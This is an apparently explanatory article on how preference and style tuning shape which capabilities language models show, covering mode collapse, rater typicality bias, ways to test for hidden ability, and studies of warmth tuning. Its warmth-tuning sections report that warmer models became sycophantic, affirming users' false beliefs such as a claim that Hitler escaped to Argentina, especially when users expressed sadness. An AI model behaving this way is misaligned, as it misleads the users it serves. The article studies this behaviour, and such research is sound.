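# How style and safety tuning affect which unfamiliar model capabilities can be seen

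## What a model can do, what it shows, and how tuning comes between them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Developers first train the network on a huge body of text. They then turn it into an assistant such as ChatGPT through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions, write pleasantly and decline harmful requests. Post-training changes which of the model's possible outputs a user is likely to see. Much of it adds abilities or makes existing ones easier to reach. It can also make correct but unusual answers rare, or train the model to refuse requests it could have answered. Someone who tests the assistant in the usual way may then wrongly conclude that it can't do something.

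### How an assistant model is made

In pretraining, developers show the network text from the web, books and code, and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gives more probability to the token that really came next. This produces a base model, which only continues text. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, an executive order, online gambling law and a note about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, also correctly names Bush, but it then gives only the dates of his two terms and stops.

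Supervised fine-tuning is the first step in that tidying. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developers train the network further to predict the next token in these answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described an influential early version of the whole process at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors to write demonstrations, trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts, and got a model that followed instructions.

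The contractors then ranked outputs for the same request, over some 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. A reward model is a second network that takes in a request and an answer and returns a single score. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the usual formula for the fit:

P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ( R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l) )

Here x is the request, y_w the answer the rater preferred, y_l the one the rater rejected, R the score, and σ an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If two answers score equally, a rater is equally likely to prefer either. If one scores 2 points higher, the chance that a rater prefers it is about 88%. The formula has no term for truth, but the reward model will learn to favor correct answers if raters can judge correctness and care about it. It will learn a preference for length or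 warmth just as readily. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to use. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what people want, and hard optimisation exploits its errors, so the objective includes a penalty for drifting from a frozen starting model:

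maximise the average of R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The symbol π stands for the model in training and π_ref for the frozen one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the two have moved apart, and β sets the price of moving. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) compares the penalty to an elastic band. One can work out which model would do best under this objective: it gives each answer a probability proportional to

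π_ref(y | x) · exp( R(x, y) / β )

If the starting model writes two answers equally often, the reward for one is 0.5 higher, and β is 0.1, that answer becomes about 148 times as likely as the other at the optimum. A small difference in reward can therefore produce a large difference in probability, although the lower-reward answer keeps some probability. If raters tend to prefer conventional text when two answers are equally correct (typicality bias), the less likely answer will tend to be the unusual one. The numbers are illustrative, and real training only approximates the optimum.

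*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO, which trains the assistant on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers with a simple loss and without reinforcement learning. It derives from the same objective, so the raters' tastes still shape the result. Both methods are preference training, which trains a model towards outputs that people, or a model standing in for them, rate higher. Style tuning is preference training that targets tone, warmth, format or readability, while safety tuning targets refusal, caution and disclaimers. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely a matter of style, with a smaller gain in capability. Not all the effects are cosmetic, since the OpenAI team's tuned models gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions.

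Reinforcement learning can also work without raters when answers are checkable. A program compares the model's final answer with a known solution, or runs its code against tests, and the result determines the reward. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a team at the Chinese company DeepSeek applied this method directly to a base model. Single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The team skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. The resulting model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning. For its successor, R1, the team added a reward for keeping to one language, which suited human readers better but slightly lowered performance. They also added reward models for helpfulness and safety.

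Developers usually repeat these stages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they keep updating the preference data, safety policies and reward models. This makes it hard for an outsider who sees only the finished assistant to tell which stage produced a given behavior.

### Capability and displayed behaviour

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence from performance. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. Infants who drop their toys with no apparent thought for gravity may still know that unsupported objects fall, and may only have poor motor control. When psychologists staged puppet shows in which objects floated in mid-air, infants stared measurably longer at the floating objects, as if surprised.

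Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, but this may be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. To remove this obstacle, researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction so that it does not depend on a model "knowing" anything. Performance is how closely behaviour matches some standard of success, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. In an example they take from Hu and Frank, one can ask a model which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or compare the probabilities it assigns to the two. Comparing probabilities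 often gives better results, because the question also requires the model to judge grammar in words, a skill that has little to do with tracking subject-verb agreement. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) goes further and suggests that, for these models, the probabilities are the natural place to look for competence and the prompted answers are the performance.

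That suits grammar better than mathematics or programming, where people want to know whether the model can solve the problem or write the program. It is more practical to distinguish capability from displayed behaviour. Capability is what a model can do with some reasonable form of prompting or light training. Displayed behaviour is what it does when someone asks in the ordinary way.

Much depends there on what counts as "reasonable". Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a model that ignores its input and picks every token at random. With enough luck it will produce any given text, but it would be silly to credit it with the ability to do so. A model also doesn't show that it can add by answering 57 to 23 + 34 if the prompt told it to output 57 whatever the question. They propose, roughly, that a model has a capability when it would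 reliably succeed if it "tried". They treat the prompt and the sampling settings as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where someone is inspecting vases. On this view, a jailbreak prompt, which gets a model to answer what it would normally refuse, changes the background conditions but not the capability.

Light training fits Harding and Sharadin's account less well. They identify a model by its architecture and parameters. Training changes the parameters, so on a strict reading the trained model is a different model. Its success is still indirect evidence about the original model, but how strong that evidence is depends on how much the training could have taught.

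Reliability also comes in degrees. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by a model's probability of success on a task. Below a lower threshold, success is practically impossible, and above a higher one, it is dependable. A correct behaviour that tuning has made rare falls between the two. If it appears once in a thousand attempts under an ordinary prompt but nearly every time under a better one, it seems fair to say the model had the capability all along.

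### What "unfamiliar" means

An unfamiliar behaviour is an output, method or ability that people rarely meet in human text or do not expect of a model. Unfamiliarity does not indicate whether a behaviour is right. Firestone's examples of odd machine behaviour include an image classifier that wrongly labelled an overturned school bus a snowplow. R1-Zero's bilingual reasoning was also strange, but it led to many correct answers. Unfamiliar outputs are often mistakes, and anyone who looks for hidden abilities in a model will find plenty of nonsense that looks deep.

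The opposite error, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is to deny that a method is real competence because humans do the task differently. A method should be judged by whether it works on new cases. They point out that a network which had learned a general procedure for addition would be competent at addition even if no person adds that way, whereas a giant table of memorised sums would not be.

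A claim of hidden ability needs a verifier, meaning a check of correctness that doesn't depend on style, such as a proof checker, a sound test suite or the result of a game. Verifiers are imperfect; for example, one that checks only the final answer will accept a lucky guess. Poetry and advice may have no verifier, so claims of hidden ability in those areas are much weaker.

### Four explanations of a low score

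Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can prove that there are infinitely many primes without using Euclid's proof. Nearly every textbook gives that proof, which multiplies all the primes on a supposedly complete list and adds one to get a number with a prime factor missing from the list. Paul Erdős gave a less common argument. Every whole number up to N is a perfect square times a product of distinct primes. If there were only k primes, there would be at most 2^k such products and at most √N possible squares, so there could be at most 2^k·√N whole numbers up to N. But there are N of them, which is more than 2^k·√N once N exceeds 4^k. The argument is short and valid, but a reader who expects Euclid's may need a second look to see that it is a proof.

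The tester collects twenty answers and scores the model at zero. The counting proof may have become rare, so that the model writes it once in a thousand attempts and gives Euclid's proof the rest of the time. The model may instead refuse, saying that it cannot offer original mathematics, or claim that Euclid's is the only elementary proof. Or the model may have written the counting proof, and the grader rejected it because it lacked the reference solution's step of adding one. The remaining possibility is that the model lost the ability or never had it, and every attempt at a counting proof fails.

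More than one of these can be true at once, so the order of testing matters. It makes sense to check the grading first, because if the grader rejects every counting proof, collecting ten thousand more answers will still give a score of zero. Grading is also the easiest thing to check, since the answers already exist. The tester can give them to a mathematician who doesn't know where they came from, or translate them into a formal language for a proof checker. If answers that failed now pass, the grader was at least part of the problem.

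Rare successes take more samples to detect. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at one in a thousand, twenty attempts have a 2% chance of turning up the proof and three thousand have a 95% chance. Repeated sampling can mislead when a test has only a few possible answers, because a model that guesses at random, like Harding and Sharadin's, will eventually pass. Such a model will not produce a page of valid proof in any practical number of attempts.

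A tester with access to the model's probabilities can also compare those it gives to the proof and to a flawed copy, such as one that counts 2k products of primes instead of 2^k. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly states that a base model that cannot answer a psychological test in the required format may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to alternative completions. This is weaker evidence for the proof, because giving a high probability to someone else's argument is easier than finding it.

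When a model refuses a request or denies that it can do a task, testers can reword the request and compare the responses. They can also try the request on a helpful-only model, a version that the developers trained to follow instructions well but not to refuse. A model's statement that it cannot do something is also a product of its training, so testers can check it by getting the model to attempt the task and then verifying the attempt.

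An ability that tuning removed and one the model never had look the same in the tuned model's outputs, so telling them apart requires earlier versions of the model. If the base model produces valid counting proofs and the assistant does not under any prompt, tuning has either hidden the ability or destroyed it. A little further training helps determine which. If training on a few examples that contain no counting proofs restores the ability, it was probably still there. If the ability returns only after training on many worked solutions, that training may have taught it again. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats the popular idea that safety training changes a model's outputs without fully changing what underlies them as an unsettled hypothesis about particular models and interventions.

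If the base model also fails, and none of the tester's prompts or rounds of light training produce the behavior, the tester is in roughly the same position as Nim's teachers. An untried method might still work, but each fair attempt that fails makes it more likely that the model never had the ability.

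## How a preference for familiar text makes unfamiliar answers rare

Assistant models often give nearly the same answer each time someone repeats a request. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five requests for a joke about coffee all produce the same pun about a coffee that got mugged. Researchers call this mode collapse. The model puts most of its probability on one answer (the mode of the distribution) or a few close variants, even when many others would be just as good. This makes jokes dull, and it can also mislead a tester who asks for a proof, sees only Euclid's, and concludes that the model knows no other.

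The pseudonymous writer Janus described the problem in language models in 2022. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, cite a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made answers more alike, within one prompt and across different prompts. Researchers at first mostly attributed the problem to the algorithms. Some argued that a single reward model cannot represent raters who disagree, and others that the usual training objective amplifies majority tastes.

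*Verbalized Sampling*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, attributes more of the problem to the ratings. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have encountered before, and that they judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. If raters do the same, even a perfect reward model will pass their typicality bias on to the assistant.

### From raters' taste to the model's answers

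Zhang and colleagues write the reward as a sum:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

As before, x is the request and y an answer. The term r_true is the part of the reward that reflects real usefulness. The next term measures familiarity using the logarithm of π_ref(y | x), the probability that the base model gives to the answer, because a network trained to predict a huge body of text gives more probability to typical text. The logarithm is zero for a certainty and becomes more negative as the answer becomes less likely. The weight α represents how much raters care about typicality, and it is zero if they judge only quality. The noise term ε(x) depends only on the request, so it shifts every answer's reward equally and cancels out when answers to the same request are compared.

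At the optimum of preference training, each answer has a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), where β is the price of drifting from the starting model. Substituting the sum for r turns the familiarity term into exp((α/β) · log π_ref), which is just π_ref raised to the power α/β. That combines with the π_ref already there:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp( r_true(x, y) / β ), with γ = 1 + α/β

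Here π* is the ideal tuned model, and ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. Whenever α is above zero, γ is above 1, and raising probabilities to a power above 1 shrinks small ones more than large ones. The effect on equally good answers resembles lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how freely a model picks less likely tokens, except that training has built the effect into the model. A smaller β strengthens the effect because it lets training move the model further toward higher reward, which includes the bias.

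The derivation uses the base model both to measure typicality and as the frozen reference model for the penalty. In practice, developers usually use the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference. Training still favours typical answers, but the fine-tuned model's output probabilities also enter the formula, so γ alone no longer describes the result.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a base model proves that there are infinitely many primes with Euclid's argument nine times in ten and with Erdős's counting argument one time in ten. If each proof counts as a single answer, the two are equally good, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, then γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.729 and 0.001, so the counting proof's share falls from 10% to 0.001/0.730, or about 0.14%. In twenty attempts, the base model would have an 88% chance of producing the counting proof at least once, while the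 tuned model would have less than a 3% chance.

If the counting proof is better than Euclid's by a quality advantage of d, that advantage multiplies its odds relative to Euclid's proof by exp(d/β), while the typicality term divides them by 9^(α/β), which is 81. The two effects cancel when d equals α · ln 9, or about 1.1. If d is smaller, training makes the counting proof rarer even though it is better.

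| Quality advantage of the rarer proof | How often raters judging quality alone would choose it | Its probability after tuning (10% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.14% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.0% |
| 1.0 | 73% | 7.0% |
| 1.1 | 75% | 10% |
| 1.65 | 84% | 50% |

The middle column uses the formula that converts a difference in reward into a rater's probability of preferring one answer. With these settings, the counting proof becomes rarer unless raters who ignored familiarity would choose it about three times in four. Answers that start out rarer need a larger advantage. A proof that the base model writes once in a thousand attempts would need an advantage of about 3.5, so such raters would have to choose it 97% of the time.

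### Do raters favour typical text?

To test whether α is above zero, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset that rates each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, and computed each answer's average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. Answers with a higher average tended to be rated more helpful, with a fitted α of 0.57 ± 0.07 for Llama and 0.65 ± 0.07 for GLM. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair got the higher helpfulness rating about 59% of the time. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α was slightly lower, at 0.46 for Llama and 0.49 for GLM.

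These values cannot be used in the example about primes, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is a sum over its tokens, whereas the fit used the average per token. For two answers of 200 tokens each, a coefficient of 0.57 on the per-token average is only about 0.003 per unit of whole-answer log-probability. With β at 0.25, γ would then be about 1.01 instead of 3. The bias could still matter, because the whole-answer log-probabilities of long texts can differ by tens of units. If one answer's average were 0.4 higher per token, the optimum would multiply its odds relative to the other by about 2.5. That is a much weaker effect than in the example, and the HelpSteer result supports the direction of the effect better than any particular size.

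The team also took 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and counted how often a base model assigned the preferred answer a higher probability. Across five base models the figure ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, where chance would give 50%. It was lowest for a set of summaries rated by people, at 51.6% to 56.4%, and with 2,500 pairs the bottom of that range could be due to chance. These datasets mostly lack separate correctness ratings, so the preferred answers may have been right more often. In one of them, UltraFeedback, the ratings came from GPT-4, so it is poor evidence about people. The main evidence is therefore HelpSteer.

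### What else the HelpSteer result could mean

A base model's probability for a text only roughly indicates how familiar people find it, because probability also reflects grammar, length and the number of ways to phrase the same idea. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared the tokens to which Google's Gemma base models gave the highest probability with those that reward models scored highest. "The" and "A" ranked high on many of the probability lists, probably because so many answers start with them. "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" ranked near the top for the base models but not for the reward models. The base models were given a different prompt, so the comparison is rough, but probability and reward clearly do not rise and fall together token by token.

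Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found that very short texts can score as surprising just because they are short. When they scored stories without the writing prompt, the one-word story "Silence" came out as extremely surprising because the model had no context from which to predict it. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by scoring answers in the context of the request. However, their regression has no term for length, so a preference for longer, more detailed answers could account for part of α.

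Conventional text may also deserve its higher rating. A student who asks about primes will probably find Euclid's proof easier to follow and can check it against almost any textbook, which makes it more helpful, though no more correct. Nik Khah and Bahreini also cite earlier work in which the quality of generated text fell at both ends of the likelihood range, so some of the less typical answers in HelpSteer were probably worse. In the formula, these advantages of conventional text belong in r_true, but the regression would include them in α. The counting proof becomes rare whether or not the raters were wrong to mark it down.

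Equal correctness ratings can also hide real differences. A rater may give the same correctness mark to an answer with a trivial slip and one with a worse slip, then rate the second as less helpful. If base models assign the worse slip a lower probability, the rater's good judgement will look like a bias in the regression. The regression can also underestimate the bias. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters under time pressure may rely on superficial features. If familiar wording makes an answer seem truer, hurried raters will have marked it up on correctness too, and matching pairs on correctness will have hidden part of the bias. A study that had experts verify each answer, and that held length and clarity fixed, would measure the bias better than a larger sample of the same ratings.

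### What reward models favour

A reward model's scores can reflect preferences that the raters never had, partly because the model is usually built from a language model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models rank text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, even after accounting for training data. Some typicality bias may therefore come from the base model. *Rectify Evaluation Preference* (2025) found a related pattern in grading, where critic models were more likely to label a solution wrong when its text was hard for them to predict.

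Reward models also respond to surface features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text among the features it tries to correct for. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested such features by altering one at a time, such as by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases. The preference models disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of evaluations, which suggests that popular taste doesn't explain every quirk of an assistant.

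The direction of these preferences also varies. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, pairing a wrong answer with either a concise or a wordy correct one. An older model favoured wordiness. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that preference, penalised wordiness and so picked the wrong answer more often when the correct one was long. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. They also found that reward models score text up or down according to how closely it resembles a particular language model's style, which again need not mean that they prefer typical text.

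Some favoured styles are unusual by human standards. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, studied a Mandarin construction that rejects one idea and asserts another, like the English "not X, but Y". It was 2.5 to 9.2 times as frequent in the writing of five commercial models as in a collection of human writing. Five reward models then scored the original sentences and versions with the two halves reversed. Even when the two versions had equal scores for general quality, three of the reward models favoured the original in 73% to 78% of comparisons, excluding ties. Another had a weaker preference for the original, and the fifth favoured the reversed order. Training on such scores would make a model's prose more uniform but less like ordinary human prose, so a loss of variety is not by itself evidence of typicality bias.

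Reward models can also respond to content. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of good answers to the same question, one that met a particular user's needs and one that avoided them. The most accurate model, Google's Gemini-3-Flash, chose the suitable answer in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the topic, without seeing anything about the user. The team reports that the pairs offered no stylistic shortcut. Human raters scored the unsuitable answers somewhat lower for general helpfulness (4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, against 4.9 or more), which may have helped the models choose, but that would still be a response to content.

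### Where the variety goes

If raters' tastes were the main cause of mode collapse, most of the loss of variety should come with preference training. Researchers can check this in several open model families whose developers publish a copy of the model after each training stage. Zhang and colleagues measured how much poems from Tülu 3 70B differed in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues did the same for two versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, from mathematics to fiction. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor (roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step) of OLMo-2 models as they wrote stories.

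| Source | Model | Drop at supervised fine-tuning | Drop at DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Tülu 3 70B | 54% | 22% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B Think | 62% | 4% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 38% | 23% |
| *Beyond Surface Alignment* | OLMo-2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| *Beyond Surface Alignment* | OLMo-2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% |

For Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, the figures are shares of the base model's diversity. In four of the five rows, diversity fell more during supervised fine-tuning, when nobody compares one answer with another, than during DPO. Typicality bias in the ratings therefore cannot explain all of the loss, although preference training did roughly halve the diversity that Tülu 3 had left.

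Nik Khah and Bahreini's results are consistent with this. They had models from each training stage write stories and measured how predictable the stories were to an unrelated base model, a measure close to the typicality in Zhang and colleagues' formula. Supervised fine-tuning made stories from the Zephyr family 24.9% less surprising per token, and those from OLMo-2 9.2% less. After DPO the reductions were slightly smaller, at 24.0% and 7.0%. DPO did make the stories more predictable to each family's own trained model, so the writing kept moving towards a house style but did not become more predictable to the unrelated model. When the same models judged which story was better, training barely increased their preference for predictable ones.

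The data used for fine-tuning explain some of the narrowing. Karouzos and colleagues note that the Think version learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by only two other models, while the Instruct version drew on a wider range of sources and narrowed less at that stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. The same paper cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it, so the pattern in the table is not universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' outputs were more varied than the target text, and that fine-tuning can correct either too much or too little variety.

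Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the favourites are already present in the base model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand examples, 30 of which taught it the format for a metaphor without mentioning the test topics. The fine-tuned model still had strong favourites for most topics, and usually compared time to a river, for example. When they added one training example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still used the river in 48% of its answers and never used the sandwich. It took five to seven copies of the sandwich example for the model to start using that metaphor, whereas a single example of a metaphor it already favoured made that metaphor much more common.

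This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' formula, in which training exaggerates the base model's existing preferences. It also suggests that unfamiliar answers are at a disadvantage before any rater sees them. Fortier and colleagues add that some prompts make base models converge on a few answers without fine-tuning, which weakens the idea that base models give varied answers until tuning narrows them.

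Lost variety matters here only if it included correct answers. Karouzos and colleagues compared the loss among all outputs with the loss among correct ones on six tasks with checkable answers. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% of the narrowing remained when they counted only correct answers, so most of the lost variety was errors. The share that remained was 57% to 64% on mathematics and 83% on a test of following instructions. Quality often rose as variety fell. Olmo's tuned versions lost 63% of their variety in fiction, yet a model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. The tuned versions' stories were more formulaic, but a reader who wanted only one story would probably still choose theirs.

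### Rewards for checkable answers

When a program can check the answer, the reward doesn't have to depend on what people prefer. Suppose a proof checker gives 1 for a valid proof and 0 for anything else. This reward has no typicality term, so α is 0 and γ is 1. At the optimum, invalid proofs become less likely, but Euclid's proof is still nine times as likely as the counting proof. R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese fits this account, since it persisted through training on checked answers.

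Karouzos and colleagues also tested six versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for things like correct mathematics or working code. These versions kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but that can't be attributed to the type of reward alone, because they also skipped supervised fine-tuning. Some of the diversity came from mistakes, as they solved only 50% to 61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, while the Think version solved 93%.

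Checkable rewards can still make a rare method rarer. In the Instruct version of Olmo 3, the final stage of reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K. That stage had no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without one, any mixture of correct answers gets the same maximum reward, so nothing keeps the ratio of the two proofs at nine to one. Training also reinforces only what the model writes. If the counting proof appears once in a thousand attempts, most batches will contain no example of it, while Euclid's proof becomes slightly more likely each time. Developers may then reintroduce raters' preferences at a later stage, as the DeepSeek team did with R1.

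## What training for warmth and readability costs in accuracy

Preference training can narrow the range of answers a model gives and still leave the one a user sees correct, but some style tuning also makes that answer wrong more often. The evidence is strongest for warmth, which developers of companion apps and general assistants now train for. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to sound warmer and counted the extra errors. They define warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer good intentions. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what the user believes, whether or not it is correct.

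### How five models became warmer

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users donated. Ibrahim and colleagues sampled equally from six kinds of request, including requests that ChatGPT had refused, because leaving these out might have taught the models to stop refusing. The sample contained 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies, and GPT-4o rewrote every reply to be warmer.

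The 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* includes the instructions GPT-4o was given for rewriting replies. GPT-4o had to preserve every fact, leave code and equations alone and add little length, while expressing empathy, validating the user's feelings, offering reassurance and writing as if to a close friend. The team compared only 50 of the 3,667 rewritten replies with the originals to check that the rewriting had preserved the content.

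They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. All five models date from 2024, so the effects may differ in size in current assistants. The team scored warmth by using GPT-2, an older model, to compare how probable a reply is after words like "My friend said" and after words like "The stranger said". Human raters also found the trained models warmer. Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the team compared each original model with its version after two passes.

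The team used questions whose answers could be marked right or wrong. They took 500 each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exams), and 125 prompts about conspiracy theories and other disinformation from the MASK benchmark. They reworded the medical questions so that a user seemed to be asking about a relative. The models answered in free text, GPT-4o marked the answers, and the team checked a sample of those marks against human judgements.

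### More errors, mostly invisible to general benchmarks

The original models gave wrong answers 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the disinformation task and 4.9 on TriviaQA. In a regression that adjusts for differences between models and tasks, warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 points and multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by about 1.5. That increase in odds would raise a 10% error rate to about 14.5% and a 35% error rate to about 45%.

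The warm models also wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters rather than 877, and shorter replies tended to contain more errors. Length explains little of the increase in errors, because the average rise was still 6.99 points after the team adjusted for it.

General benchmarks mostly did not reveal the problem. Four of the five warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school math questions. The fifth, Llama 8B, lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests on AdvBench, a safety test, about as often as the originals. MMLU and GSM8K require answers in a fixed format, which leaves little room for conversation.

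### Sad users and mistaken users

Ibrahim and colleagues then repeated the same questions with an added sentence in which the user mentioned an emotion, described their relationship with the model or said how much was at stake. Mentioning an emotion widened the gap in errors between warm and original models to 8.87 points, while mentioning the stakes left it at 7.42 and describing a relationship reduced it to 6.55. Sadness accounted for most of the effect of emotion, widening the gap to 11.9 points, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. The gap shrank to 5.24 points when users expressed admiration or deference towards the model.

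In another set of prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer, for instance by asking for the capital of France and saying they thought it was London. This made all the models less accurate, but the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The University of Oxford's summary of the study, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, gives the example of a question about whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model replied that he killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm model invited the user to explore an intriguing piece of history, and said that many people believe he escaped and that declassified American documents support the idea.

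The same summary says that warm models made 10 to 30 points more errors, and the *Nature* paper's abstract gives that range too. The averages in the paper's results reach 10 points only when users express sadness or a false belief, so the range is a poor guide to ordinary questions. The main figures measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 7.43 points | Average rise in the error rate on plain questions |
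| 60.3% | Rise on plain questions relative to each task's original error rate, averaged over tasks |
| 8.87 points | Gap between warm and original models when the user mentions an emotion |
| 11.9 points | Gap when the user expresses sadness |
| 11 points | Gap when the user states a false belief |
| 12.1 points | Gap when the user states a false belief and mentions an emotion |
| About 40% | Relative increase in how often warm models affirmed false beliefs |

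Some of these errors clearly occur because the model is less willing to contradict the user. A user's sadness can't remove a fact from a model's parameters, so if the gap grows by four or five points when the user is sad, the model must be responding to the sadness. The same reasoning applies when the user states a false belief. The gap is then 11 points, and subtracting the gap on plain questions suggests that about four of those points come from deferring to the user. This estimate is rough because the averages come from separate regressions.

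The errors on plain questions are harder to classify as hidden or lost knowledge. TruthfulQA and the disinformation prompts can lead a model to repeat a falsehood even if the user states no belief, so a more agreeable model could do worse on them without having lost any knowledge. That explanation fits TriviaQA less well, because it consists mostly of simple factual questions. The stable MMLU scores suggest that the larger models kept most of their knowledge, but they don't show that the models kept the particular answers they got wrong. Part of the loss on TriviaQA could be either kind until someone tests it, for example by telling a warm model to answer in a few plain words or by sampling many answers to the questions it missed.

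### Was warmth the cause?

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the training text. To test for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with replies that GPT-4o had rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. They consistently made fewer errors than the warm models, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

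The comparison with cold training is good evidence that the fine-tuning procedure alone did not cause the loss of accuracy. It is weaker evidence that warmth itself did, because a cold rewrite also removes padding and gets to the answer sooner. For GPT-4o, the team also had to use a lower learning rate in the cold training, which would disturb the model less because the updates are smaller.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) used a different control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They built a larger version of the ShareGPT data, with 15,870 conversations, and trained one set of models on warm rewrites and a control set on ChatGPT's original replies. The table below averages the changes they report for TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, three of the sources that Ibrahim and colleagues also used.

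| Model | Change after training on original replies | Change after training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.3 points | −6.0 points |
| Qwen3 8B | −5.7 points | −6.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −9.0 points | −5.3 points |

The three models lost an average of 6.3 points when trained on the original replies and 5.9 when trained on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that this happened mainly because the models were trained on long conversations but tested mostly on single questions.

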